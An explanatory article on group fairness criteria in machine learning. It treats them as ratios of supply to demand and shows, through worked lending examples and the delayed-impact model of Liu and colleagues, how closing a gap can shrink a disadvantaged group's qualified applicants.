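# Fairness ratios and the level of demand: how reducing bias can shrink a disadvantaged group's demand

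## Fairness criteria as ratios of supply to demand

Group fairness criteria are numerical tests for systems that make decisions about people, such as credit scoring, hiring filters and the rationing of medical care. Each test compares a rate across groups defined by, for example, sex or ethnicity. The rate might be the share of applicants who get a loan, or the share of creditworthy applicants who do. Most of the tests in common use cover a single batch of decisions. But banks and health services make decisions repeatedly, and last year's decisions affect who applies this year and how likely those people are to repay, or to be ill.

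In *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated bank to make money while giving creditworthy applicants from two groups a similar chance of a loan. One group started with lower credit scores. The gap in approval rates shrank during training, partly because the bank approved more creditworthy people from that group and partly because the group had fewer creditworthy people. Hardly anyone would want a struggling group to become less creditworthy, but this narrows the measured gap because the approvals then cover a larger share of the creditworthy people who remain.

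### Four criteria and what they divide by

Suppose a bank approves or refuses each loan applicant, and each applicant would either repay or default. Applicants who would repay are called qualified, and a group's qualification rate is the share of the group that is qualified.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates among all applicants in each group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, called it statistical parity and described it as requiring that the people who receive a given decision have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to it. A lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. And if the groups repay at different rates, a lender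 who predicted repayment perfectly and approved only those who would repay would fail the test.

Equalised odds requires groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that keeps only the first requirement. Accuracy parity requires the lender to be wrong equally often in each group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) credits accuracy parity to a 2017 paper by Zafar and co-authors, and points out that a perfect predictor satisfies it even when qualification rates differ between groups.

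All of these rates are conditional probabilities, and a conditional probability is a quotient. For a group $g$, let $q_g$ be its qualification rate, the probability that one of its applicants would repay, and let $r_g$ be the probability that one of its applicants both would repay and gets a loan. The rate behind equal opportunity is then

$$\text{approval rate among qualified applicants} = \frac{r_g}{q_g}.$$

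Multiplying the numerator and denominator by the number of applicants in the group turns the numerator into the number of qualified applicants whom the bank approved and the denominator into the number of all qualified applicants. Xu and colleagues call the first number the group's supply and the second its demand. The group's benefit rate is its supply divided by its demand, and the bias is the difference between the highest and lowest benefit rates among the groups.

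| Criterion | Supply (above the line) | Demand (below the line) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approved applicants | All applicants |
| Equal opportunity | Approved applicants who would repay | All applicants who would repay |
| Equalised odds (two ratios, both of which must match) | Approved applicants who would repay; approved applicants who would default | All applicants who would repay; all applicants who would default |
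| Accuracy parity | Applicants about whom the bank was right, approved or refused | All applicants |

The word "supply" fits most naturally for demographic parity and equal opportunity, where it means loans the bank approves. Under accuracy parity, a correct refusal also counts as supply. The extra ratio in equalised odds counts loans to people who will default on them, and these loans may not benefit those people at all.

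A hypothetical example shows how much a fairness ratio depends on its denominator. Suppose 100 people from group A and 50 from group B apply for a loan, and 60 of the applicants from group A and 20 from group B would repay it. The bank approves 50 applicants from group A, of whom 48 would repay, and 18 from group B, of whom 16 would repay.

For demographic parity, the benefit rates are 50/100 = 0.50 in group A and 18/50 = 0.36 in group B, a bias of 0.14. For equal opportunity, they are 48/60 = 0.80 and 16/20 = 0.80, a bias of zero. The same 68 loans therefore look unfair to group B if demand there means 50 applicants, and even-handed if it means 20 qualified ones. Accuracy parity counts the bank's correct decisions, and its rates are 86/100 = 0.86 in group A and 44/50 = 0.88 in group B, slightly favoring group B. The example also illustrates the objection about perfect foresight, since a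 bank that approved exactly the people who would repay would have approval rates of 0.60 and 0.40, and its bias under demographic parity would rise to 0.20.

The same fractions often appear in the technical literature in another notation. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), for example, gives the demographic parity ratio as (TP+FP)/(TP+FP+FN+TN). In lending, true positives (TP) are approvals of people who would repay, false positives (FP) are approvals of people who would default, false negatives (FN) are refusals of people who would repay, and true negatives (TN) are refusals of people who would default. For group B the ratio is (16+2)/(16+2+4+28), or 18/50 again.

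*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) observes that many fairness criteria compare the average of some function across two groups. For demographic parity, the function equals 1 for an approved person and 0 for anyone else. The paper proves that passing any finite checklist of such criteria cannot certify fairness, because some further criterion fails whenever the two groups' data differ. A simpler limitation matters more here. An average is a total divided by a head-count, so the average alone does not show how large the head-count was.

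### Three meanings of demand

In these ratios, "demand" means the quantity in the denominator, not people wanting something as in everyday speech. That quantity differs between fairness criteria.

Under demographic parity and accuracy parity, demand is the total number of applicants. It may fall because people found credit elsewhere or because they gave up on a bank that kept refusing them, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

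Under equal opportunity, a group's demand is its number of qualified applicants. In lending, this excludes people who want a loan but would default on it, and also creditworthy people who never apply, at least when the data cover only applicants. A fall in this demand is usually bad news, since it tends to mean that fewer people in the group could repay a loan.

In medicine, policing or disaster relief, demand is the number of cases of need. Besides lending, Xu and colleagues simulated a vaccination programme, where the benefit rate is vaccinations given per new infection, and an inspection problem, where the benefit rate is the share of incidents that are discovered. Such programmes aim to reduce infections and incidents. The vaccination ratio is a slightly odd benefit rate, because most people who get a vaccine have not just fallen ill, so the ratio can exceed one.

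The fairness criterion determines which sense of "demand" applies, so whether a fall in the disadvantaged group's demand is good or bad depends on the criterion.

The ratio for cases of need is older than the supply-demand vocabulary. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018; published in conference proceedings in 2019) considers an authority that divides a limited resource, such as loans or police officers, among several groups. Each group contains a varying number of "candidates", the people the authority wants the resource to reach. An allocation is fair if a candidate's chance of being reached is about the same in every group. This chance is the number of candidates reached divided by the number present, averaged over the possible numbers of candidates.

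Donahue and Kleinberg (2019), in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, use "demand" to mean the people in need. In their opening example, a committee has two generators, each able to power one house, to divide between two villages on a stormy coast. In any week, village A has a 0.4 chance of losing power in two houses and village B has a 0.7 chance of losing it in three, so average need is 0.8 houses in village A and 2.1 in village B. Sending both generators to village B serves the most houses, 1.4 a week on average, but leaves village A with nothing. If each village gets one generator, houses in need get power at a rate of 0.4/0.8 = 0.50 in village A and 0.7/2.1 = 0.33 in village B. Donahue and Kleinberg calculate these rates by dividing average supply by average demand, whereas Elzayn and colleagues average the ratio itself. Donahue and Kleinberg prefer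 their version because it gives each person the same weight.

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Xu and colleagues then applied the terms "supply" and "demand" to the classification criteria as well, which gave all of these tests a common form, supply divided by demand. They treated the allocation rule of Elzayn and colleagues as a special case of equal opportunity.

In both allocation papers, the decision-maker cannot affect demand. This assumption is less realistic for police officers than for generators, which do not cause or prevent storms. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that policing also aims to prevent crime, but for simplicity they consider only catching offenders. In their model, the number of crimes in a district follows a fixed distribution, however many officers patrol there.

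### From one round to many

The classification criteria rest on the same assumption, though it is easier to overlook there. When a bank works through one batch of applications, the applicants have already applied, and the criterion takes as given whether each of them would repay. The bank can therefore change only the numerator of the benefit rate, not the denominator. If the benefit rate of group B rises, the bank must have approved more people from group B, so the benefit rate is a sensible measure to watch.

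A criterion of this kind is static, meaning that it considers one round of decisions and treats the population as given. According to *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024), most fairness notions in machine learning assume that the process generating the data does not change. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines static fairness by its assumption of a constant environment.

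Three more terms describe repeated decisions. A policy is the rule that the decision-maker uses to turn observations, such as a credit score and a group label, into a decision. A round is one cycle in which people apply, the decision-maker approves some of them under the policy, and those borrowers repay or default. Feedback is the effect of those outcomes on the people who apply in the next round.

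*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) presents a lending model that has all three in a simple form. Each person has a score, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. A borrower's score rises by a fixed amount after repayment and falls by a fixed amount after default, while the score of someone the bank refuses doesn't change. The bank's approvals in the first round therefore help determine how many people are likely to repay in the second. Under equal opportunity that number is demand, so the bank's own policy affects the denominator of the ratio.

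Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, reports Google simulations of a similar lending problem. A lender bound by equal opportunity sometimes set a lower bar for the group with worse credit than a lender seeking only profit would have. The group received significantly more loans, but its credit scores also fell further behind the other group's. Srinivasan leaves open whether the group was better or worse off, since that depends on whether one measures welfare by loans received or by credit standing. Equal opportunity cannot settle this, because it compares approval rates only among applicants who are qualified at the time. If, a year later, only 10 of the 50 group B applicants in the invented example would repay, and the bank approved 8 of those 10, the benefit rate would still be 0.80.

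A bank might not notice such a decline. It learns who repays only by lending, so the qualified people it turns away never appear as qualified in its records. Srinivasan mentions this as a weakness of testing fairness on stored data. The allocator in the model of Elzayn and colleagues has the same problem, because it observes only how many candidates it reached. Whenever the resource runs out, it knows only that there were at least that many.

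In the appendix to their paper, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, which divides a group's total supply over time by its total demand over time, ignores the absolute level of demand. They write that static criteria ignore it too, because the decision-maker typically has no control over demand in a single round, but over many rounds the decision-maker has some. Reducing bias tends to raise the disadvantaged group's benefit rate, and they warn that this can lower the group's demand, which is welcome when demand means infections but a problem when it means qualified applicants.

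In Xu and colleagues' lending simulation, the number of qualified applicants in the disadvantaged group fell only mildly under the methods that took fairness into account, while the number of them who got loans rose a good deal. Under their own method, the benefit rates of both groups rose. They concluded that none of their simulations needed a correction for the level of demand, though they thought one might be crucial in other applications.

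## What equal ratios leave out

Suppose a bank approves 160 of the 200 qualified applicants in one group and 60 of the 100 in another. Under equal opportunity, the benefit rates are 0.80 and 0.60, so the bias is 20 percentage points and the smaller group is disadvantaged. A few years later, the larger group's figures are the same, but the smaller group has only 60 qualified applicants, and the bank approves 48 of them. The smaller group's benefit rate is now also 0.80 (48/60), so the bias is zero. But that group gets 12 fewer loans than before and has 40 fewer applicants who could repay one.

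The bank could also have reached a bias of zero by approving 80 of the original 100 qualified applicants. Equal opportunity gives that outcome the same score as the one in the example, even though the group would have had 32 more loans and 40 more qualified applicants.

### Scale invariance

The reason is elementary. If a group has supply $S$ and demand $D$, then multiplying both by the same positive number $k$ leaves the benefit rate where it was:

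$$\frac{kS}{kD}=\frac{S}{D}.$$

The ratio is 0.80 for 48 out of 60, 80 out of 100 and 160 out of 200. The bias doesn't change either if one group doubles in size while another halves, as long as each group's ratio stays the same. This property, called scale invariance, holds for demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and accuracy parity, because they all compare ratios.

This omission has practical consequences for regulation. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in the delivery of housing ads. The company agreed to reduce what the settlement calls variance. To calculate it, Meta takes the absolute difference between each group's share of an ad's impressions (single showings of the ad) and its share of the eligible audience, then adds up the differences and halves the total. If men get 40% of the impressions and women 60%, and each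 group makes up half the eligible audience, the variance is 0.1, whether Meta showed the ad a thousand times or a million times.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the compliance target has the same gap. It requires, for instance, a gender variance below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and a small ad counts as much as a huge one. Meta could therefore comply while fewer people in every group saw the ads. The researchers ran pairs of otherwise identical campaigns, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction reduced variance, but the corrected ads reached fewer different people for the same budget. The researchers also tested a simpler method, budget-splitting, which gave all groups more exposure than Meta's system did, so reducing variance did not require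 that loss of reach. In this case supply shrank rather than demand, but figures based on shares would not show a drop in either.

### The exchange rate between demand and supply

Scale invariance covers the case where supply and demand change in proportion. For other changes, let $z = S/D$ be the group's starting benefit rate, and let supply change by $\Delta S$ and demand by $\Delta D$, with some demand remaining. The rate rises exactly when

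$$\frac{S+\Delta S}{D+\Delta D} > z.$$

Multiplying through by the new demand gives $S+\Delta S > zD + z\,\Delta D$, and since $zD = S$, this simplifies to

$$\Delta S > z\,\Delta D.$$

In the example, $z$ is 0.60, supply falls by 12 and demand falls by 40. The threshold is 0.60 × (−40) = −24. The change in supply, −12, is above this threshold, so the rate rises. With the same fall in demand, the bank could have cut approvals by up to 24 without the group's rate falling below 0.60.

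A fall of one unit in demand therefore makes up for a loss of $z$ units of supply. For small changes, it also raises the rate by about as much as $z$ extra units of supply would. For larger changes, each unit of demand removed has the same effect as more than $z$ units of supply, and the exact number equals the group's final rate. For example, suppose the bank has approved 60 of 100 qualified applicants. Removing 25 of those it refused gives 60/75 = 0.80, and approving 20 more people gives 80/100 = 0.80, so each person removed has the same effect as 0.8 of a loan.

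The same trade-off appears when a computer adjusts the policy in small steps. If $\theta$ is some setting of the policy, such as the credit score it requires, then

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\left(\frac{S}{D}\right)=\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{dS}{d\theta}-z\,\frac{dD}{d\theta}\right).$$

Xu and colleagues train their policies with a formula of this form, applied to totals over time. The factor $1/D$ makes the rates of small groups more sensitive, since one extra loan adds one percentage point to the rate of a group with 100 qualified applicants and half a point to that of a group with 200. The factor $z$ means that losing demand raises the rate more, compared with an extra loan, when a group is already well served. Losing ten qualified people has roughly the effect of one extra loan at a rate of 0.10 and of nine extra loans at 0.90. So as a policy raises a group's rate, losing demand becomes a more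 effective way to raise it further, compared with lending.

$z$ can exceed one when the benefit rate can, as with vaccinations per new infection. At three vaccinations per infection, preventing one infection raises the rate about as much as giving three more vaccinations.

### Who drops out

The condition also shows that a fall in demand does not always help the rate. Start again from 60 approvals among 100 qualified applicants. If someone whom the bank would have refused drops out, the rate rises to 60/99, or about 0.606. If someone whom the bank would have approved drops out, it falls to 59/99, or about 0.596. (When the rate is already one, the bank refuses no qualified applicant, and a departure makes no difference.)

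If the bank treats everyone who remains as it did before, the group's approval rate rises only when the people who drop out had a lower approval rate than the group as a whole. In the example, the 40 missing people must then include 12 whom the bank would have approved and 28 whom it would have refused, an approval rate of 30% against the group's 60%. If 40 people had dropped out at random, the bank would have approved about 24 of them, and the rate among those remaining would have stayed near 60%. If it would have approved all 40, the rate would have dropped to 20/60, or 33%.

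The losses could plausibly fall mostly on people the bank refuses. A bank that lends by credit score refuses the qualified applicants with the lowest scores, who are probably also the most likely to become unable to repay after a setback. But the arithmetic doesn't guarantee this. A policy can also close the gap while demand grows, since 96 approvals among 120 qualified applicants is also a ratio of 0.80. Whether reducing bias shrinks demand depends on how loans affect the people who get them and how refusals affect the rest.

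### Four ways to close a gap

A gap between two benefit rates depends on four numbers, and changing any one of them can close it. Each example in the table starts from 60/100 in the disadvantaged group and 160/200 in the other.

| Change | What closes the gap in the example | If demand meant cases of need |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the disadvantaged group's supply | 20 more approvals, giving 80/100 | More help for the disadvantaged group |
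| Lower the disadvantaged group's demand | 25 fewer qualified applicants, all people the bank refused, giving 60/75 | Fewer people in need in that group |
| Lower the other group's supply | 40 fewer approvals, giving 120/200 | Less help for the other group |
| Raise the other group's demand | About 67 more qualified applicants, all refused, giving 160/267 | More people in need in the other group |

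In practice, policies combine changes in supply and demand. In the lending simulation of Xu and colleagues, the disadvantaged group's supply rose and its demand fell. In their vaccination simulation, demand hardly changed, and the gap closed because the disadvantaged group got more vaccinations and the other group got fewer. In their inspection problem, where an agency divides its attention among five sites, the gap closed largely through demand, as incidents became rarer at the worst-served site and more common at the best-served one. Fairness therefore improved partly through an increase in incidents. However, the researchers identified the best- and worst-served sites again at each step of training, so some of the change in incidents may come from one site replacing another in those positions.

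### The levelling-down objection

Cutting the better-served group's supply, or adding to its demand, lowers that group's rate but may do nothing for the disadvantaged group. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Parfit (1995) named this general worry the Levelling Down Objection. The objection is to the view that inequality is bad in itself, and not only because it causes envy or puts some people in the power of others. If that view is right, ending an inequality must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. The view therefore implies that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way better, even though it would do nothing for the blind, which many people find impossible to believe.

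Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they would oppose blinding anyone. Parfit argues that this reply misses the objection, which is that levelling down is in no way good, even if egalitarians agree that it is worse on balance. Parfit (2012) later held that a moral theory can be at fault for what it treats as making an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are right. He thought that people who consider inequality unjust, rather than bad in itself, could avoid this objection. They can hold that the worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down to theirs.

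Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, defends the stronger kind of egalitarianism. He thinks the objection depends on a false assumption, which he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. If justice requires that people fare as they deserve, one world can be worse than another because its sinners fare better, even though its saints fare just as well and it is worse for nobody. Without the Slogan, Temkin sees little left of the objection beyond an insistent denial that equality has value of its own. He holds that equality "is not all that matters" but "matters some", so he accepts that a world in which only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world in which all are, but he wouldn't blind anyone.

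That reply works only if something else in the decision takes account of people's welfare. In lending, often nothing does. The simulated bank of Xu and colleagues maximises its cash minus a penalty for bias, so it weighs profit against equality and considers applicants' prospects only as far as they affect either one. The vaccination simulation is better here because the agency's reward is the healthy share of the whole population, so an extra infection in any group lowers that reward.

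Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) applied the levelling-down objection to fairness criteria in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They use the term "levelling down" only where the loss to the better-served group does not cause the gain to the other, which excludes redistribution such as moving a fixed stock of vaccine from one group to another. They observe that a developer can satisfy demographic parity by approving any share of applicants from 0% to 100%, as long as the share is the same in every group. Developers usually choose the most accurate system that passes. Accuracy falls least when they change the decisions about which the system is least confident, and both groups contain some of these. So the usual solution turns some refusals into approvals in the disadvantaged group and some approvals into refusals in the other.

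Their example of the harm is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. A hospital can have the system flag more of the doubtful cases among Black patients, though this leads to some unnecessary scans. Once the hospital has done this as much as it can, it can close the remaining gap only by having the system miss more cancers among white patients, which doesn't help any Black patients.

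Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the introductory example code of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on a standard dataset with three different criteria. Each time, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the other group's fell. To test whether the fall was necessary, they replaced parity with a minimum rate for every group. Women's rate of favourable decisions then rose to match men's, which stayed the same, but overall accuracy was lower. These results come from the same data they used to tune the system, so they show that such a solution exists, but not how well it would work on new cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues also complain that developers usually report only the gap between groups, which makes it impossible to tell who gained and who lost.

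They do not condemn every case of levelling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, which made white residents worse off without benefiting Black residents. But when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, gay and lesbian residents saw it as a step towards equal rights. Levelling down can be a tactic in a campaign for something better, but an algorithm that flips doubtful decisions is not part of such a campaign unless its developers start one.

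The worked example at the start is a different problem from levelling down, which harms the better-off group and leaves the worse-off group where it was. The example is in one way worse, because only the worse-off group loses. The groups move further apart in creditworthiness, from 100 qualified applicants against 200 to 60 against 200, and only their approval rates become equal. Temkin's defence of equality does not justify this outcome, because an egalitarian who cares about people's lives would see both less welfare and more inequality.

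A minimum rate doesn't help either, since approving 48 of 60 qualified applicants meets a floor of 0.80. The floor would have to apply to something other than the ratio. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equal expected utility across groups with a floor for each group, set by what the group would have had without any fairness requirement. If utility included the ability to repay a loan, such a floor could rule out the outcome in the example, though someone would have to estimate how the group would have fared without the requirement.

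### Why use ratios at all

Counting loans instead of using the ratio can make a group seem better off just because it has more qualified applicants. Suppose the disadvantaged group's qualified applicants double from 100 to 200 and its approvals rise from 60 to 80. The group has 20 more loans, but the bank now refuses 120 qualified people instead of 40, and the benefit rate has dropped from 0.60 to 0.40. Requiring equal numbers of loans would be no better, because a group of 50 would have to receive as many as a group of 5,000. A decision-maker who maximised the number of people served could also neglect small groups altogether, as in Donahue and Kleinberg's example of the two villages.

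Dividing by demand removes these effects, so one can compare a small group with a large one, or a group with itself after its population has grown. Mittelstadt and colleagues think parity measures are useful as a warning that a system treats groups differently, but they object to using them to decide which system to deploy.

There is also a philosophical case for leaving the level out of a test of fairness. In John Broome's theory, which Piller defends in *Treating Broome Fairly*, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a duty owed to a particular person to provide her with some good. People with equal claims should therefore get equal amounts, and the distribution is perfectly fair even if they all get very little or nothing. Broome adds that claims ought to be satisfied, but he treats this as a separate requirement of morality in general. On this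 view, a ratio can be a good test of fairness because it leaves out the level, and whoever uses it has to check the level separately.

How someone checks the level matters once decisions change who has a claim. If qualified applicants have a claim to a loan, the disadvantaged group in the example goes from 60 satisfied claims to 48, which is worse, but also from 40 unsatisfied claims to 12, which looks like progress. Someone who checked the level by counting qualified people without a loan would therefore miss the problem. Most of the improvement comes from people who can no longer repay and so, presumably, no longer have a claim. Neither the approval rate nor the number of unsatisfied claims reflects their loss of creditworthiness.

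## How lending to close a gap can reduce the number of qualified applicants

To narrow a gap in approval rates, a bank usually has to approve more people from the disadvantaged group, and the extra borrowers are the ones it had thought least likely to repay. Borrowers who repay improve their credit records, but those who default damage theirs, which may make them less likely to repay another loan. If enough of the extra borrowers default, the group ends up with fewer qualified applicants than before.

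Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when lending to close a gap between groups reduces the number of qualified applicants. Their model covers one round of lending and its effect on credit scores, and most later simulations of fair lending build on it.

### The one-round model

In the model, each group has a score distribution $\pi(x)$, the share of its members with each credit score $x$. Someone with score $x$ repays a loan with probability $\rho(x)$, which rises with $x$. The bank approves a fraction $\tau(x)$ of the people with score $x$, and the group's selection rate is the share of all its members who get a loan.

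As in Jabbari and Wang's model, a score rises by a fixed amount after repayment, falls by a fixed amount after default and otherwise stays the same. In their simulation, Liu and colleagues set the gain at 75 points and the loss at 150, so a borrower's expected change in score is

$$\Delta(x)=75\,\rho(x)-150\,\bigl(1-\rho(x)\bigr)=225\,\rho(x)-150.$$

This is zero when the repayment probability is two thirds. A borrower with a probability of 0.8 gains 30 points on average, and one with a probability of 0.6 loses 15, even though that person will probably repay. The change in the group's mean score adds up these expected changes over everyone who gets a loan:

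$$\Delta\mu=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

For any given selection rate, the bank does best for itself and for the group's mean score by lending to the people with the highest scores. So one can plot the change in mean score against the selection rate alone, which gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. The curve starts at zero, where nobody gets a loan. It climbs while the bank is lending to people with a repayment probability above two thirds, peaks when the bank runs out of them, and then descends. If the bank keeps going, the curve may cross zero again. (In a group where nobody's probability is above two thirds, the curve only goes down.)

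Liu and colleagues say a lending policy causes improvement if a group's mean score rises, stagnation if it doesn't change, and active harm if it falls. A policy causes relative harm if it leaves the mean score lower than a bank interested only in profit would have, even if the score has risen. Lending either too little or too much can cause relative harm.

### From scores to qualified applicants

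The outcome curve measures scores, but demand under equal opportunity is a number of people. If $n(x)$ people have score $x$, the expected number of qualified applicants is

$$D=\sum_x n(x)\,\rho(x).$$

The same sum, expressed as a share of the group, is the denominator in Liu and colleagues' formula for equal opportunity. A loan to someone with score $x$ changes it by an expected

$$\rho(x)\,\rho(x+75)+\bigl(1-\rho(x)\bigr)\,\rho(x-150)-\rho(x).$$

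Suppose for simplicity that every 50 points on the score adds 0.1 to the repayment probability. If the bank lends to 100 people whose probability is 0.6, about 60 repay and their probability rises to 0.75, while about 40 default and theirs drops to 0.30. The next time they apply, the expected number who would repay is 60 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.30 = 57. If the bank had refused all of them, the expected number would have stayed at 60.

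In this example, a disadvantaged group has 300 applicants, 100 each with repayment probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Its demand is 190. The table shows what happens as the bank lends to more of these applicants.

| Who gets a loan | Benefit rate under equal opportunity | Change in mean score | Qualified applicants next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 190 |
| The 100 at 0.8 | 80/190 = 0.42 | +10 | 196 |
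| Also the 100 at 0.6 | 140/190 = 0.74 | +5 | 193 |
| Everyone | 190/190 = 1.00 | −7.5 | 185.5 |

A bank that loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.75, so without a fairness requirement it would lend only to the first 100. If the other group's benefit rate is 0.74, the bank can close the gap by also lending to the second 100. This is relative harm, because demand still grows, but by 3 instead of 6. If the other group consists entirely of safe borrowers and the bank approves them all, it must lend to everyone in the disadvantaged group to match that rate, and demand falls below 190.

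In this model, the gap closes because supply rises, and demand falls afterwards as a fairly small side effect. Lending to everyone leaves the group with about 10 fewer qualified applicants in the next round than the profit-seeking bank does, but borrowers repay 110 more loans. There are also 90 more defaults, and the borrowers who default bear most of the harm.

Scores and demand move together in this example because the repayment probability rises in a straight line with the score. If the curve flattens near the top, the mean score can rise while demand falls. Suppose a borrower at 0.70 would move up only to 0.75 after repaying but down to 0.40 after defaulting. The expected score rises by 7.5 points, but the expected repayment probability falls to 0.645. Where the curve is steeper above the borrower's score than below it, demand can grow while the mean score falls. Liu and colleagues note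 that many of their results also hold for other measures of a group's well-being, so one could put demand into the model directly. However, the outcome curve would keep its shape only if people with higher scores gained more from a loan, and a flat top can break that condition.

### How each criterion sets the selection rate

Whether a fairness criterion causes harm depends on where it puts the disadvantaged group on the outcome curve. Liu and colleagues compare three profit-maximising banks. One has no fairness constraint, one must satisfy demographic parity, and one must satisfy equal opportunity.

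They assume that any loan on which the bank expects to make money also raises the borrower's expected score. If repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, this holds when the bank loses more than twice as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. That is plausible for ordinary lending, because the bank can lose the money it lent but can earn only the interest. Under this assumption, a bank with no fairness requirement never causes active harm. The assumption might fail for a lender with high enough fees. If a default cost the lender only 1.5 times what a repaid loan earned, it would break even at a repayment probability of 0.6 and would lower some borrowers' expected scores even without a fairness requirement.

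Under demographic parity, the bank must choose one selection rate for both groups. Because it seeks the highest total profit, the larger group has more influence on that rate. If the disadvantaged group is small, the common rate ends up close to the one the bank would have chosen for the other group, which can be far too high for the disadvantaged group's scores. If the disadvantaged group is somewhat larger, the common rate may be only moderately higher than the rate an unconstrained bank would have chosen for it, and may raise its mean score more than that rate would have.

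Equal opportunity can cause harm through overlending in the same way, but it is often more cautious because it compares only people who would repay. Liu and colleagues prove that there are cases in which demographic parity causes active harm and equal opportunity causes improvement. They assume that the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, with the disadvantaged group's shifted down, that the probability of repayment is linear in the score, and that lending to everyone in the disadvantaged group who scores above its average would raise the group's mean score.

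Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it otherwise would, which demographic parity never does when that group starts with the lower selection rate. This happens when repayment probabilities vary widely within the group. Suppose 30 of the group's 100 members have a repayment probability of 0.95 and the other 70 have a probability of 0.05. A bank that approves only the first 30 has a selection rate of 30%, but it reaches 28.5 of the group's 32 expected qualified members, or 89%. If the bank approves 60% of the other group but reaches only 68% of its qualified members, the disadvantaged group is better served under equal opportunity, despite its lower selection rate. The bank may then close the gap by cutting loans to the disadvantaged group.

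Liu and colleagues find the same patterns when the bank faces a penalty for the gap, as the simulated bank of Xu and colleagues does, instead of having to meet a criterion exactly. As the penalty grows, the bank's policy moves from the unconstrained one towards the constrained one.

### The credit-score data

To see which cases are realistic, Liu and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which the US Federal Reserve had published with repayment records by race. The scores run from 300 to 850. The researchers compared Black people with non-Hispanic white people, treating the groups as 18% and 82% of the population. They counted a person as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. They let the repayment probability at a given score differ between the groups, as it did in the data but not in the theory.

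They tried two assumptions about the bank's profits. In one, a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.80. In the other, a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, and the bank breaks even at about 0.91.

| Policy | Default costs 4 times the profit | Default costs 10 times the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | No active harm | No active harm |
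| Equal opportunity | No active harm; about the same score change for Black applicants as profit only | No active harm |
| Demographic parity | Mean score of Black applicants falls | No active harm |

Demographic parity does more harm when the bank is less cautious about defaults. Such a bank wants to lend to a larger share of white applicants, and matching that share means lending to Black applicants with lower scores. A very cautious bank lends to fewer people in both groups, so it can equalize the rates without lending to applicants with scores as low. Liu and colleagues note that a bank this cautious may turn down people whose scores would have risen if they had received loans, in which case a fairness criterion can help by pushing the bank to lend more.

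Demand as demographic parity defines it stays the same throughout this simulation. Demand as equal opportunity defines it shrinks if lower scores mean fewer people who can repay, but equal opportunity did no active harm in these data. The simulation therefore supports the general worry about lending to close a gap, but it is weaker evidence that equal opportunity shrinks the denominator of its own ratio.

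The result also depends on the gain of 75 points, the loss of 150 and the two profit ratios, all of which the researchers chose rather than measured. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the scores are old. The gap between the groups has persisted, though. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, which uses a different scoring system, reports average scores in 2020 of 719 for white people and 621 for Black people. The gap was 97 points at age 30 and 92 points at age 60.

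### When the scores are wrong

So far the bank has known how likely everyone is to repay. Liu and colleagues also consider a bank that systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. Such a bank lends to fewer people in that group than it would with accurate scores, whether it is unconstrained or bound by demographic parity. The same is true under equal opportunity if the errors meet a further condition.

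Fairness criteria are less risky and more useful when the bank underestimates repayment probabilities. If it estimates a borrower's probability at 0.6 when it is really 0.7, it expects a loan to lower the borrower's credit score by 15 points on average, when the loan would actually raise it by 7.5. An unconstrained bank also misses more loans it should have made, so there is more room to improve on its policy.

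Such errors are plausible. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) gives the example of people whose scores are low because they have a short credit history, not because they are unlikely to repay. Scores can also be less precise for some groups without being too low on average, a problem that the theorem of Liu and colleagues doesn't cover. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates, from a model of the US mortgage market, that making scores equally precise across groups would roughly halve the disparities in approval rates and in misallocated credit for disadvantaged groups.

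Errors also complicate the link between scores and demand. When someone with a short credit history repays a first loan, their score may rise only because the bank has learned more about them, though they are no more creditworthy than before. A default can also reveal financial trouble that was already there. The model treats every change in score as a real change in the chance of repaying, so it may exaggerate both the harm and the benefit of a loan.

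### Lending over many rounds

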